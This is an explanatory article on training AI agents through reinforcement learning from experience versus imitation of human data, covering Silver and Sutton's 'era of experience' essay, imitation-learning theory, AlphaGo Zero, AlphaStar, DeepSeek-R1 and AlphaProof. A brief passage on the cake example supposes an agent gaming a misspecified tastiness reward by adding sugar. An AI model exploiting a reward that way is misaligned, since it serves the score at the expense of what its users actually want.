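# Training AI agents from grounded interaction instead of static human data

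## Two ways for an agent to learn

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions and observes their results. It may write and run code, operate a web browser, play a game or steer a robot. Developers train agents in two main ways. In imitation learning, the agent learns to reproduce what people have written or done. It learns from static human data, a record that people produced before training and that the agent's actions cannot change. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, a score records how well things turned out, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the agent learns from experience, the data it produces by acting in an environment and observing the results.

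Most current agents learn in both ways, first from human text and then by trial and error. Researchers disagree about how far the balance should shift toward trial and error. David Silver and Richard Sutton made the best-known case for learning from experience in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025). They predicted that agents would soon learn mostly from their own interactions and would surpass people by doing so. Silver worked on the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at Google DeepMind, and Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning.

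### Agents, environments and rewards

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, whose standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Suppose an agent has to repair a computer program that fails one of its tests. The environment is whatever the agent acts on and receives information from, here the program's files and the software that runs the tests. At each step the agent takes an action, such as opening a file, changing a line or running the tests. It then receives an observation, such as the contents of the file or a list of failures. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action given what it has observed so far. It usually assigns a probability to each possible action, so the same agent may open one file on its first attempt and a different file on its second.

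The reward is a number the agent receives after each action. In the example, it is 1 when the agent runs the tests and all of them pass, and 0 otherwise. A passing run ends the episode, which is one self-contained attempt. The program then returns to its broken state and the agent starts again.

An agent trained only to raise its next reward would never learn to open a file, because opening a file earns nothing. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

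Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, with k running from 0 upwards

Here Gₜ is the return from step t, Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 1, every reward counts equally, which works when episodes end. If experience never ends, a γ below 1 keeps the sum finite.

Discounting gives quicker repairs a higher return. With γ = 0.9, an agent that opens the right file, corrects the line and runs the tests receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return from the start is 0.9² = 0.81. An agent that first opens two wrong files needs five steps, so its return is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66.

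A value function gives the average return an agent can expect from a situation if it keeps following its current policy. If the policy takes the three-step route half the time and the five-step route the other half, the value of the starting point is about 0.73. Opening the right file earns a reward of 0 but raises the value to 0.9, because only two steps remain. An agent with an accurate value function can therefore recognise a good move before it knows the outcome. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton described in 1988, trains the function by moving each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next situation.

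### Four ways to change a policy

A language model is a policy too. Its observation is the text so far, and its action is the next token, which may be a word or part of one. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine the probability of each action. Developers use four training methods, usually in the order given here.

The first way is next-word prediction. The model reads a passage that a person wrote and assigns a probability to the word that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 2.3 if the model gave the word a 10% chance and about 0.7 if it gave 50%. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower this penalty over an enormous quantity of text. The text includes many program repairs, good and bad, but the penalty does not depend on whether a repair worked. The result is a base model, which continues a text the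 way human writers probably would have.

Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same penalty with different data. Developers collect a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, such as recordings of skilled programmers fixing bugs, and train the model to give the recorded actions a high probability. The model is still learning by imitation, so if the agent opens a file that no programmer in the recordings opened, the data contain no example of what to do next.

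Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model on people's judgements instead of their examples. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They usually model the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as an S-shaped function of the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of the high-scoring ones, normally with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The model writes these answers itself, but the scores still derive from a record of what people preferred. In the repair example, the raters chose between two proposed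 corrections by reading them, without having to run either.

In reinforcement learning from outcomes, the score comes from what the action did. Often a verifier supplies it, a program that checks whether an outcome is correct. Suppose the agent makes sixteen attempts at the repair and the tests pass on four of them. The average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt scored 0.75 above the average, and each failed attempt 0.25 below it. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more probable and those in the failed attempts less probable, in proportion to these differences. A simple form of the update to the weights from one attempt is proportional to

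(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where R is the attempt's total reward, b is the average over the batch, aₜ is the action at step t, hₜ is everything the agent had observed by then, and ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ) is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of that action.

The formula also shows how closely related the four methods are. Replacing the agent's actions with the human's recorded actions, and (R − b) with 1, turns it into imitation learning. Replacing R with the reward model's score turns it into a basic form of RLHF. In learning from outcomes, the agent chooses the actions and the environment supplies the score, so the policy can become better than any recorded behavior. But if all sixteen attempts fail, every difference is zero and the policy does not change, a problem imitation does not have. Starting from a base model that already succeeds occasionally is a practical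 way to address this, which is one reason the methods are so often used together.

### The argument for an era of experience

Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, reported that the essay was an excerpt from *Designing an Intelligence*, a forthcoming MIT Press book. The essay is short, proposes a research direction and contains no new experiments. Silver and Sutton first argue that developers have already used most of the human data good enough to improve a strong agent, or soon will, and that progress from supervised learning alone (training on examples with known answers) is slowing. They also argue that the human record lacks new theorems, technologies and scientific discoveries because nobody has made them yet, so a system that only imitates people can become competent at many things without surpassing them at the most important ones.

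The claims about a slowdown and a ceiling are independent, since an endless supply of ordinary human text would still contain no undiscovered theorem. Silver and Sutton offer no measurements for the slowdown. On the ceiling, they first say that imitation alone "likely cannot" reach superhuman intelligence across many important topics, which is easier to defend than their later claim that agents trained in the human-centred way "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge".

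"Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes training agents on data that improves as they do. The paper argues that a strong agent would soon outgrow any fixed method of generating synthetic data, whereas its own experience keeps pace because a better agent reaches harder situations and learns from them. The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof-checking system. This is good evidence that an agent can use experience to expand greatly on human data, but not that AlphaProof could have done without the human proofs.

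Silver and Sutton expect the agents of the new era to differ from chatbots in four respects.

Agents trained through grounded interaction will learn from streams, which are long, unbroken courses of experience. A chatbot, by contrast, typically handles a short exchange and carries little or nothing over to the next. A health assistant connected to a user's wearable devices could follow sleep and activity for months and adjust its advice as trends appeared. Its goals could also be months away, so a step that did harm in the short term could still be right if it led to a better result later.

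Their actions and observations will also be richer. Language models began by exchanging text with people. Silver and Sutton call this a privileged channel, since animals communicate through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else. Agents that run code and see the result, or operate a computer through its ordinary screen and controls, already go beyond that channel. Silver and Sutton expect later agents to monitor environmental sensors, point telescopes and control robotic arms in laboratories.

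Silver and Sutton expect rewards to come from the environment. Their essay lists dozens of candidate signals, including exam results, error rates, profit, crop yields, energy consumption and "likes". They repeat a 2021 hypothesis, made with two colleagues, that maximising even one such signal in a complex enough world could produce broad intelligence, because achieving a simple goal may require many skills. They accept that an agent pursuing a single fixed signal would be hard to steer towards what a particular user wants, and sketch a scheme in which user feedback adjusts how the reward combines signals.

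Finally, agents will plan and reason from experience. Today's reasoning models write out chains of thought that resemble human ones, and Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for computation. Their deeper objection is that an agent that imitates human reasoning inherits its errors. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem through spirits, and one trained on that of 300 years ago through Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each of these explanations by testing predictions against the world. An agent could do the same with a world model, a learned simulator that predicts the results of the agent's actions. The health assistant would predict how a user's heart rate would change after a recommendation to join a gym, compare the prediction with what happened, and correct the model.

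The essay places this programme in a history of three eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement learning systems mastered backgammon, Go, chess, poker, Atari games and StarCraft II. These were closed problems with an exact reward, and the methods did not carry over to open-ended tasks whose goals are hard to define. In the era of human data, language models could attempt almost anything that people write about, and much of the field turned away from learning by trial and error. Silver and Sutton think this shift lost the ability of a system like AlphaZero to find strategies in chess and Go that no person had taught it. The era of experience is meant to combine that ability with the breadth of language models. Their chart of the eras is a sketch of how much of the field's effort went into reinforcement learning. The boundaries are less sharp than the names suggest, since RLHF is a form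 of reinforcement learning but belongs to the era of human data.

Silver and Sutton also concede that the change would increase some risks. An agent that acts on its own for long periods gives people fewer chances to intervene, and one that thinks less like a human may be harder to interpret. They also list three possible benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or when its behaviour upsets people. Developers can correct a badly chosen reward as its effects become visible, though with "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Physical experiments take time, which may slow any runaway self-improvement. This delay does not apply to software and mathematics, where an agent can gather experience as fast as its computers run.

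### The cake and the recipe

Learning from the environment can include learning from people. Silver and Sutton contrast grounded reward, a score computed from what an action caused, with human prejudgement, a person's rating of an action made before its consequences are known. An expert who reads a proposed cake recipe and marks it as good or bad is prejudging it, while a person who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is supplying a grounded reward, even though the report is an opinion. Reports of tiredness after exercise, or of how much a headache hurts, are grounded in the same way. The people who make these reports are part of the agent's environment, much as a dog's owner is part of the dog's.

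Whether feedback is a prejudgement or a report of an outcome depends on when the person gives it and what evidence they have. A user can press the same button to approve a chatbot's travel advice after only reading it, which is a prejudgement, or after taking the trip, which reports an outcome.

This distinction is the basis for much of the argument that human judgment limits what an agent can learn. Suppose an agent proposes a cake made with olive oil, and an expert who dislikes the idea gives it a low mark. Training then makes such recipes less probable. Because nobody bakes the cake, no evidence can arise that the expert was wrong, and the agent cannot learn to make a cake that the expert undervalues. The agent can learn this if its reward is instead a report from someone who eats the cake.

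How much an agent gains from grounding depends on how well people can foresee the consequences of its actions. Experts often predict poorly when they judge new materials or unfamiliar strategies, and their ratings then limit what the agent can learn. If they can predict well, prejudgement takes little time or effort and spares people the failures. For example, a pharmacist who rejects a dangerous dose on sight is prejudging it, and no patient has to be harmed. Grounding also doesn't ensure that the reward measures the right outcome. If a baker wants healthy customers but rewards an agent for tastiness, the agent may just add more sugar.

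### Who is acting on the idea

In 2026 both men started companies, and the companies differ over what is wrong with present methods.

Silver's company is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, found in the British company register that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose set it up in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a company's first major round of investment). The venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google took part, according to Muvija M of Reuters. The state-owned British Business Bank put in $20 million, and the government's Sovereign AI Fund also invested. By September six more researchers and managers had joined with the title of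 cofounder, four of them Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind.

Ineffable's aim goes further than the essay's. A company statement in Morningstar's *Ineffable Intelligence Selects Google Cloud To Power Its Superintelligence Mission* gives the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge from its own experience, from basic movement to intellectual breakthroughs, "without relying on human data". Huang and Lin's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written for Sequoia, summarizes the method in part as "No pre-training", which rules out next-word prediction as a first stage. The essay asked for agents that learn *predominantly* from experience, and praised a system that began with human proofs. Ineffable therefore needs another way past the problem of the sixteen failed attempts, and it plans to train in simulators, where failures have few consequences.

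Sutton founded his company, Oak Lab, in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student, when the two left Keen Technologies, game programmer John Carmack's AI company. In his announcement, Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). In November, Javed announced an investment round co-led by Sequoia, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. The investors have not disclosed the amount (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*).

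Oak Lab starts from what its founders call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent that no amount of advance training can cover it, so an agent has to keep learning wherever it is. According to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), the company's algorithms learn from events as they happen, without storing or replaying data. The long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with the two founders, Javed concedes that this is impossible with current technology, since just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. He expects it to become feasible in five to ten years.

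Oak Lab does not reject human data. In the same interview, Sutton says there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", and Javed has no objection to any amount of training on human text before release. They object that learning stops at release, because a language model's weights then stay fixed however many people use it. Sutton does not count keeping notes about a user or adapting within a conversation as learning. This is stricter than the 2025 essay, where a footnote includes adaptation within a conversation as one form of learning from experience.

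The large laboratories, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, combine the two sources. They build a base model from human text, add demonstrations and human preferences, and then apply reinforcement learning from outcomes, mainly in programming and mathematics, where outcomes are easy to verify. Startups now sell them both kinds of material. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco startup that builds simulated workplaces where agents can practise jobs. *Paris startup OOAK passes a $100m revenue run rate* (Dina, 2026) describes another that sells AI laboratories real company records for training agents and says its sales are running at more than $100 million a year.

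## Deciding how much to take from human data

A developer can train an agent by imitation alone, by imitation followed by interaction, or by interaction alone, starting from random weights with no human examples. The Go program AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo, all of which had learned from people. The choice depends on how well an imitator performs when it acts on its own, whether it can surpass the people it copies, and how likely an untrained agent is to do anything worth rewarding.

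### How small errors compound

An imitator learns from situations the expert encountered. Once it acts for itself, its actions determine what it sees next, and one mistake can lead to a situation that no demonstration covers. For example, competent drivers almost never drift towards the edge of the road, so recordings of their driving don't show how to steer back. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much this can harm the imitator's performance.

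Suppose a task has T steps and each step can cost at most one point. The imitator disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. The chance of at least one mistake in a run is then at most εT. In the worst case a mistake spoils everything that follows, and the run loses up to T points. The expected loss is therefore at most

εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, up to half the runs go wrong and each can lose 50 points, so the average loss can reach 25. It reaches 25 only if the mistakes happen at the start of the task. If they are spread evenly over the steps, the limit is about 13, but it still grows with the square of T, so doubling the length of the task quadruples the limit.

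Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which losses of this kind do occur. A program predicts a sequence in which each item depends on the one before. In training, it always receives the correct previous item and makes mistakes 1% of the time. In use, it receives its own previous answer, so after one mistake it stays wrong until another mistake happens to correct it. Kääriäinen's formula gives about 9.4 expected mistakes over 50 steps, rather than the 0.5 that a 1% error rate would suggest.

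The loss is much smaller if the imitator also trains on the situations it reaches itself. Suppose one wrong action adds at most u to the loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The expert can be given the last step of an imitator's run, then the last two, and so on until it controls the whole run. Each handover changes the expected loss by at most u times the chance that the imitator and the expert disagree at the newly handed-over step. All T handovers together change it by at most uεT, which is 0.5 when u = 1.

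This result has two conditions. The error rate ε must hold in the situations that the imitator reaches, which is harder to achieve than a low error rate on the expert's own recordings. The expert must also be able to recover quickly from a mistake. On a mountain road with no barrier, one steering error can ruin the whole remaining journey, in which case u is close to T and the advantage disappears.

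Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), to meet the first condition. It first trains a policy to imitate recordings of an expert. The policy then performs the task, and the expert labels every situation it reached with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data so far, and repeats. At the end it keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

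One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person supplied the correct steering for about a thousand images in each of 20 rounds. Ordinary imitation did not improve as the person drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds, the DAgger policy never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching one, so the recordings never showed how to get free. The DAgger imitator also got stuck, but it was given the correct actions for those moments and learned to escape.

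The gain from DAgger depends on how much an agent's actions affect what it sees. In a third test, the program read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help with the next. Only a small part of the input depended on its own behaviour, and DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to just 85.5%.

DAgger is a compromise between human data and experience. The agent's behaviour determines which situations enter the dataset, but the expert still supplies the correct action for each one, so the method never rewards an action the expert would reject. It also takes a lot of the expert's time when the expert is a person. In the kart-racing test, a human driver had to label about 20,000 images. In the Mario test, the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, so no person had to label the situations.

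### When recordings are enough

The quadratic limit became a standard argument for interaction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the apparent gap comes from how the earlier analysis measured error. Ross and Bagnell used the fraction of steps on which the imitator and expert disagree. Foster and colleagues instead used ρ (rho), the probability that the two disagree at least once in a run.

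If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the expert and the imitator follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance of a disagreement during a run, ρ, is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and moving from the expert's situations to the imitator's adds no error. The imitator loses nothing in a run without a disagreement and at most R, the largest possible total reward, in a run with one, so its expected loss is at most Rρ. If ρ is 1% and R is 50, this bound is 0.5, the same as for an imitator that trains on its own mistakes.

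A 1% error rate over a whole run is a much stricter standard than 1% per step, so the question is whether ρ must grow as tasks get longer. Foster and colleagues proved that it need not. They trained the imitator with log loss, the penalty from next-word prediction. With n complete demonstrations and a set Π of possible policies, the limits on expected loss are, apart from constants:

- earlier analysis, counting wrong steps: R × T × log|Π| / n
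- log loss, counting whole runs: R × log|Π| / n

When each step can earn one point, R equals T, so the earlier limit grows with T² and the new one with T. Foster and colleagues also proved that no interactive method can improve on this for every set of policies, even when the expert can recover quickly from mistakes.

The proof assumes that the set of policies Π contains the expert's own, that the agent uses the same weights at every step, and that the expert is consistent. Language models do use the same weights at every step; without this, log|Π| would grow with T. If the expert sometimes chooses at random between actions, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T², and interaction does not remove that problem in general.

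The first assumption is the hardest to defend for language models. Someone who writes up a software fault has seen a screen, remembers last week's meeting and knows what a colleague tried. A model that sees only the text may have no policy that matches the writer's. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) covers the case where no available policy matches the expert's, in which next-word prediction can amplify errors. The training data contain enough information to avoid this amplification, but the paper proves a limit on how far any efficient algorithm can reduce it.

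Foster and colleagues also trained expert networks, recorded their behaviour over runs of different lengths, and trained new networks of the same design to imitate them. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider, but it did in a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, where longer strings require a more complex expert. Many jobs that developers want agents to do are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, since a long software project has more parts to keep track of than a short one.

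Robots face a further difficulty because their actions are continuous. A joint can turn by any angle, so an imitator never reproduces the expert's action exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where a disturbance dies away on its own. In the paper's construction, two systems look the same in the expert's recordings but need different corrections. A smooth, deterministic policy that imitates the expert well destabilises one of them. The result covers every training method that uses only expert recordings, including reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset.

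This is a worst case, and it did not arise in the walking task of Foster and colleagues, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also found remedies that do not require interaction. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time. Chunks of four or eight actions reduced the error in their simulations. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also limit the problem for ordinary imitation. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both ideas. But if the system itself is unstable, the error can grow exponentially in the worst case under any method that relies only on recordings.

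Compounding error does not rule out imitation for long tasks. But a low error rate on recorded examples is weak evidence that an agent will perform well by itself, so the developer has to run the agent and measure its performance.

### Whether an imitator can surpass its teachers

In chess, an agent rewarded in training only for matching people has outperformed them. This is a clear counterexample to the ceiling argument, according to which such an agent can at most equal the people it imitates.

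In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on human chess games from Lichess. The training data contained only the moves and results, not the board or the rules. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500.

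The improvement came from the way the models chose their moves. Suppose a position has one good move and six bad ones, and every player picks the good move 40% of the time and each bad move 10% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly assigns the moves these same probabilities. If it picks moves at random according to those probabilities, it plays as well as the players did. If it always picks the most probable move, it plays the good one every time. A setting called temperature controls this choice, and with a temperature near zero, the model in effect takes a majority vote of the players it learned from.

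Zhang and colleagues proved that the vote is necessary in their setting. An imitator that reproduces the proportions in the data gets the average of its teachers' rewards, which cannot exceed the best teacher's reward. In the games, most of the benefit came from a few positions where a typical player might blunder but most players would not make the same blunder.

The vote also has limits. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training data, in which moves varied less than those of weaker players, so there were fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. They also write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's ability.

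Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways a model can outdo its teacher. They invented a world of fictional people, places and facts, and trained a small language model on texts written from the perspective of simulated experts. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. Only a fifth of the experts gave the correct answer to a question, but the others' wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives, so the correct answer was still the most common.

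People often share the same misconception, and then the majority is wrong. A model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because lawyers, for example, will then have written most of the text about law. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. Their remaining case is skill generalisation, in which the model combines facts that no single expert holds. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where that writer was born, the model can combine the two facts to answer where the book's author came from.

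These results refute the simplest form of the ceiling argument but leave much of Silver and Sutton's argument intact. An imitator can surpass every individual who contributed to its data, and it can produce correct statements that none of them made. But voting cannot correct an error that nearly everyone shares, and selection requires somebody to know the answer already. Combining known facts can go further, most obviously in mathematics, where new theorems follow from known axioms. However, some chains of combined facts may be wrong, and the human data alone is often not enough to tell which. Checking them can require an experiment, such as baking a cake with olive oil when every cook in the data dislikes the idea.

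### Go: starting from nothing

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, provides the best-known evidence for dispensing with human data. DeepMind (2017) said its motive was that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable.

AlphaGo Zero began by playing random moves against itself. A single neural network took the board position as input and produced a probability for each move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, the program used this network to explore 1,600 possible continuations. This search usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to imitate the moves chosen by the search, rather than human moves, and to predict the winner. This made the next search stronger.

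After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

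| Program | Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Started from human games, then self-play | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Similar to AlphaGo Fan | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games and hand-designed features, with AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None beyond the rules | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result is limited evidence about human data, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues measured the network's effect separately by training different designs on the same games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining move choice and evaluation in one network added about 600 more. These differences could account for most of the gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Lee.

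They also ran a fairer test, training a network of the same design to predict the moves in a collection of human games. This network started out stronger than the self-taught one and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within the first 24 hours of training. The result is good evidence that self-play outperforms imitation alone in Go, but the test did not compare self-play from scratch with self-play that starts from imitation.

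Comparing AlphaGo Zero with AlphaGo Master comes closer to isolating the effect of human data. Master used the same algorithm but started from human games, and its rating was 327 Elo points lower, which suggests that starting from human games did some harm. Master also used hand-designed features, so the human games may not explain the whole difference. Master had already beaten top professionals 60 games to 0, so starting from human games may have made it weaker but did not hold it to a human level.

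AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later tended to choose variations that professionals had not known. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although beginners meet these long capturing sequences in their first lessons. Because it started from nothing, it needed millions of games to learn things that people could have taught it. This was practical because the program could play a game of Go quickly and score it exactly.

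### StarCraft: too many possibilities to start from nothing

StarCraft II also has a clear winner and lets a program play against itself, yet DeepMind relied heavily on human data for it. In this strategy game, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while much of the map is hidden. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the 2019 paper on the program AlphaStar, reports that AlphaStar was rated above 99.8% of officially ranked human players.

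AlphaStar first learned to imitate anonymised human games. DeepMind (January 2019) reported that an early agent trained only this way beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games, about the level of a gold-league human player. In the final system, imitation alone produced an agent better than roughly 84% of players. The rest of the improvement came from a league in which many agents played one another and some specialised in finding the others' weaknesses. DeepMind (October 2019) noted that all the agents the league started with had already trained on human data.

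DeepMind also kept using human data after the start. It penalised agents for moving too far from the imitator's behaviour and gave some of them extra reward for following opening strategies from human games. For comparison, DeepMind trained an agent without human data, and it was far weaker.

The size of StarCraft II explains much of this. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a game lasts for thousands of steps. A strategy may pay off only after many minutes of coordinated building, so random play almost never completes one. Two random players may still produce a winner, but it is hard to tell from the result which of their thousands of actions helped. Go, by contrast, has at most a few hundred legal moves per turn, and a program can use the exact rules to look ahead.

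### Language models: what "zero" leaves out

In January 2025 DeepSeek released two reasoning models that appeared to repeat the AlphaGo Zero result with language. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve problems by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. DeepSeek-R1 began with a few thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. Silver and Sutton quote DeepSeek's conclusion, "we simply provide it with the right incentives", as evidence that self-generated data can replace expert data.

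R1-Zero was trained without demonstrations, but it still depended on a far larger body of human data. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, so it had already learned algebra, programming languages and what a worked solution looks like. The "Zero" in its name is misleading if it suggests a blank start like that of AlphaGo Zero, whose network started with random weights.

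DeepSeek later gave a full account in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). One test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The base model answered 15.6% of the questions correctly at the start of training. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 77.9%. The finished R1, after two rounds each of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 79.8%.

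After imitating the few thousand examples, and before any reinforcement learning, an intermediate version of R1 scored 59.0% on the AIME. A first round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, still slightly below R1-Zero's. In mathematics, then, the demonstrations gave the model an early advantage that did not last.

The demonstrations mattered more for readability and instruction following. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often switched between English and Chinese, because its reward depended on the final answer and the format and did not penalise mixing languages. It also followed instructions poorly, scoring 46.6% on a test of instruction following, compared with 71.7% for the version trained on the demonstrations and 83.3% for the finished R1. In competitive programming, R1 reached a rating of 2,029, compared with 1,444 for R1-Zero.

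These differences do not isolate the effect of human examples, because R1's later fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, many of them generated by DeepSeek's own models, and its final training also used rewards based on human preferences. The comparison still supports a division of labour, since rewards based on outcomes were enough to teach the model to get mathematics right, while human examples and preferences helped it produce answers that people could use. Whether the reinforcement learning taught new abilities or drew out those the base model already had is a separate question.

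### AlphaProof: human questions and machine proofs

AlphaProof generated about a thousand proofs for every human one, but that ratio is a poor measure of how much the human proofs contributed. Even a small number of examples can matter a lot. Suppose a proof needs ten steps. An untrained agent that finds the right step one time in a hundred completes the proof once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If imitating human proofs raises its chance at each step to one in two, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. A proof checker can identify that success, and the agent can then train on it.

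DeepMind described the training in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then imitated about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in the formal language Lean. It started to search for its own proofs, and to learn from the ones that Lean accepted, only after these two stages.

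People also supplied most of the questions. DeepMind collected about a million mathematical problems in ordinary language, and another model translated them into some 80 million formal statements for AlphaProof to practise on. Some of the translations were wrong, but a proof of a mistranslated problem is still valid and useful practice. The self-generated proofs therefore depended on human judgement about which problems were worth attempting. The rules of Go supply a new problem in every game, but mathematics and most kinds of work have no such built-in supply of interesting problems.

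### The dispute over imitation

By the autumn of 2025, the disagreement had shifted to what learning is. In a September interview on the *Dwarkesh Podcast*, Sutton said that imitation is not a basic form of learning. He argued that animals learn by trying things and observing the consequences, without being shown the right action. His examples were squirrels, which don't go to school, and infants, who move their eyes and hands without copying anyone. He sees learning from examples as a late addition to a process of trial, error and prediction.

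Sutton also denied that a language model provides a useful prior, meaning an initial belief that later evidence can confirm or correct. He argued that a model that predicts text has no goal in the outside world, so nothing defines the right thing for it to say, and no feedback in ordinary use shows whether it said it. He expected systems built on human knowledge to eventually lose to systems that learn from experience and can keep improving with more computing power, as had happened before in the history of AI.

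In an October 2025 essay, Patel agreed that current models cannot keep learning on the job, but thought Sutton distinguished too sharply between imitation and reinforcement learning. Developers already start reinforcement learning from a base model, with tests and proof checkers supplying the missing ground truth. If the model's initial guesses make success more likely, they serve as a prior. Patel compared human text to fossil fuel, a limited resource that may still be a necessary step towards something better. He also noted that the AlphaGo versions trained on human games were superhuman, even though later versions were trained without them.

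Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, took up Sutton's comparison with animals in an essay the same month. He observed that a newborn zebra can run within minutes, too soon to have learned by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. Developers cannot rerun evolution, and Karpathy called training on internet text "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a network enough knowledge to begin learning. He accepted that the resulting language models are unlike animals and described them as ghosts, imperfect copies of what people have written.

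Karpathy's argument weakens the inference from animals to machines. Even if a squirrel never imitates, it does not start from nothing, so its example cannot show that an agent should start from nothing. But evolution supports Sutton's view in one respect, because it selected animals by a consequence in the world, their survival, whereas next-word prediction selects for resemblance to a text. The zebra example shows that a good starting point is valuable, but not that human text is the best one.

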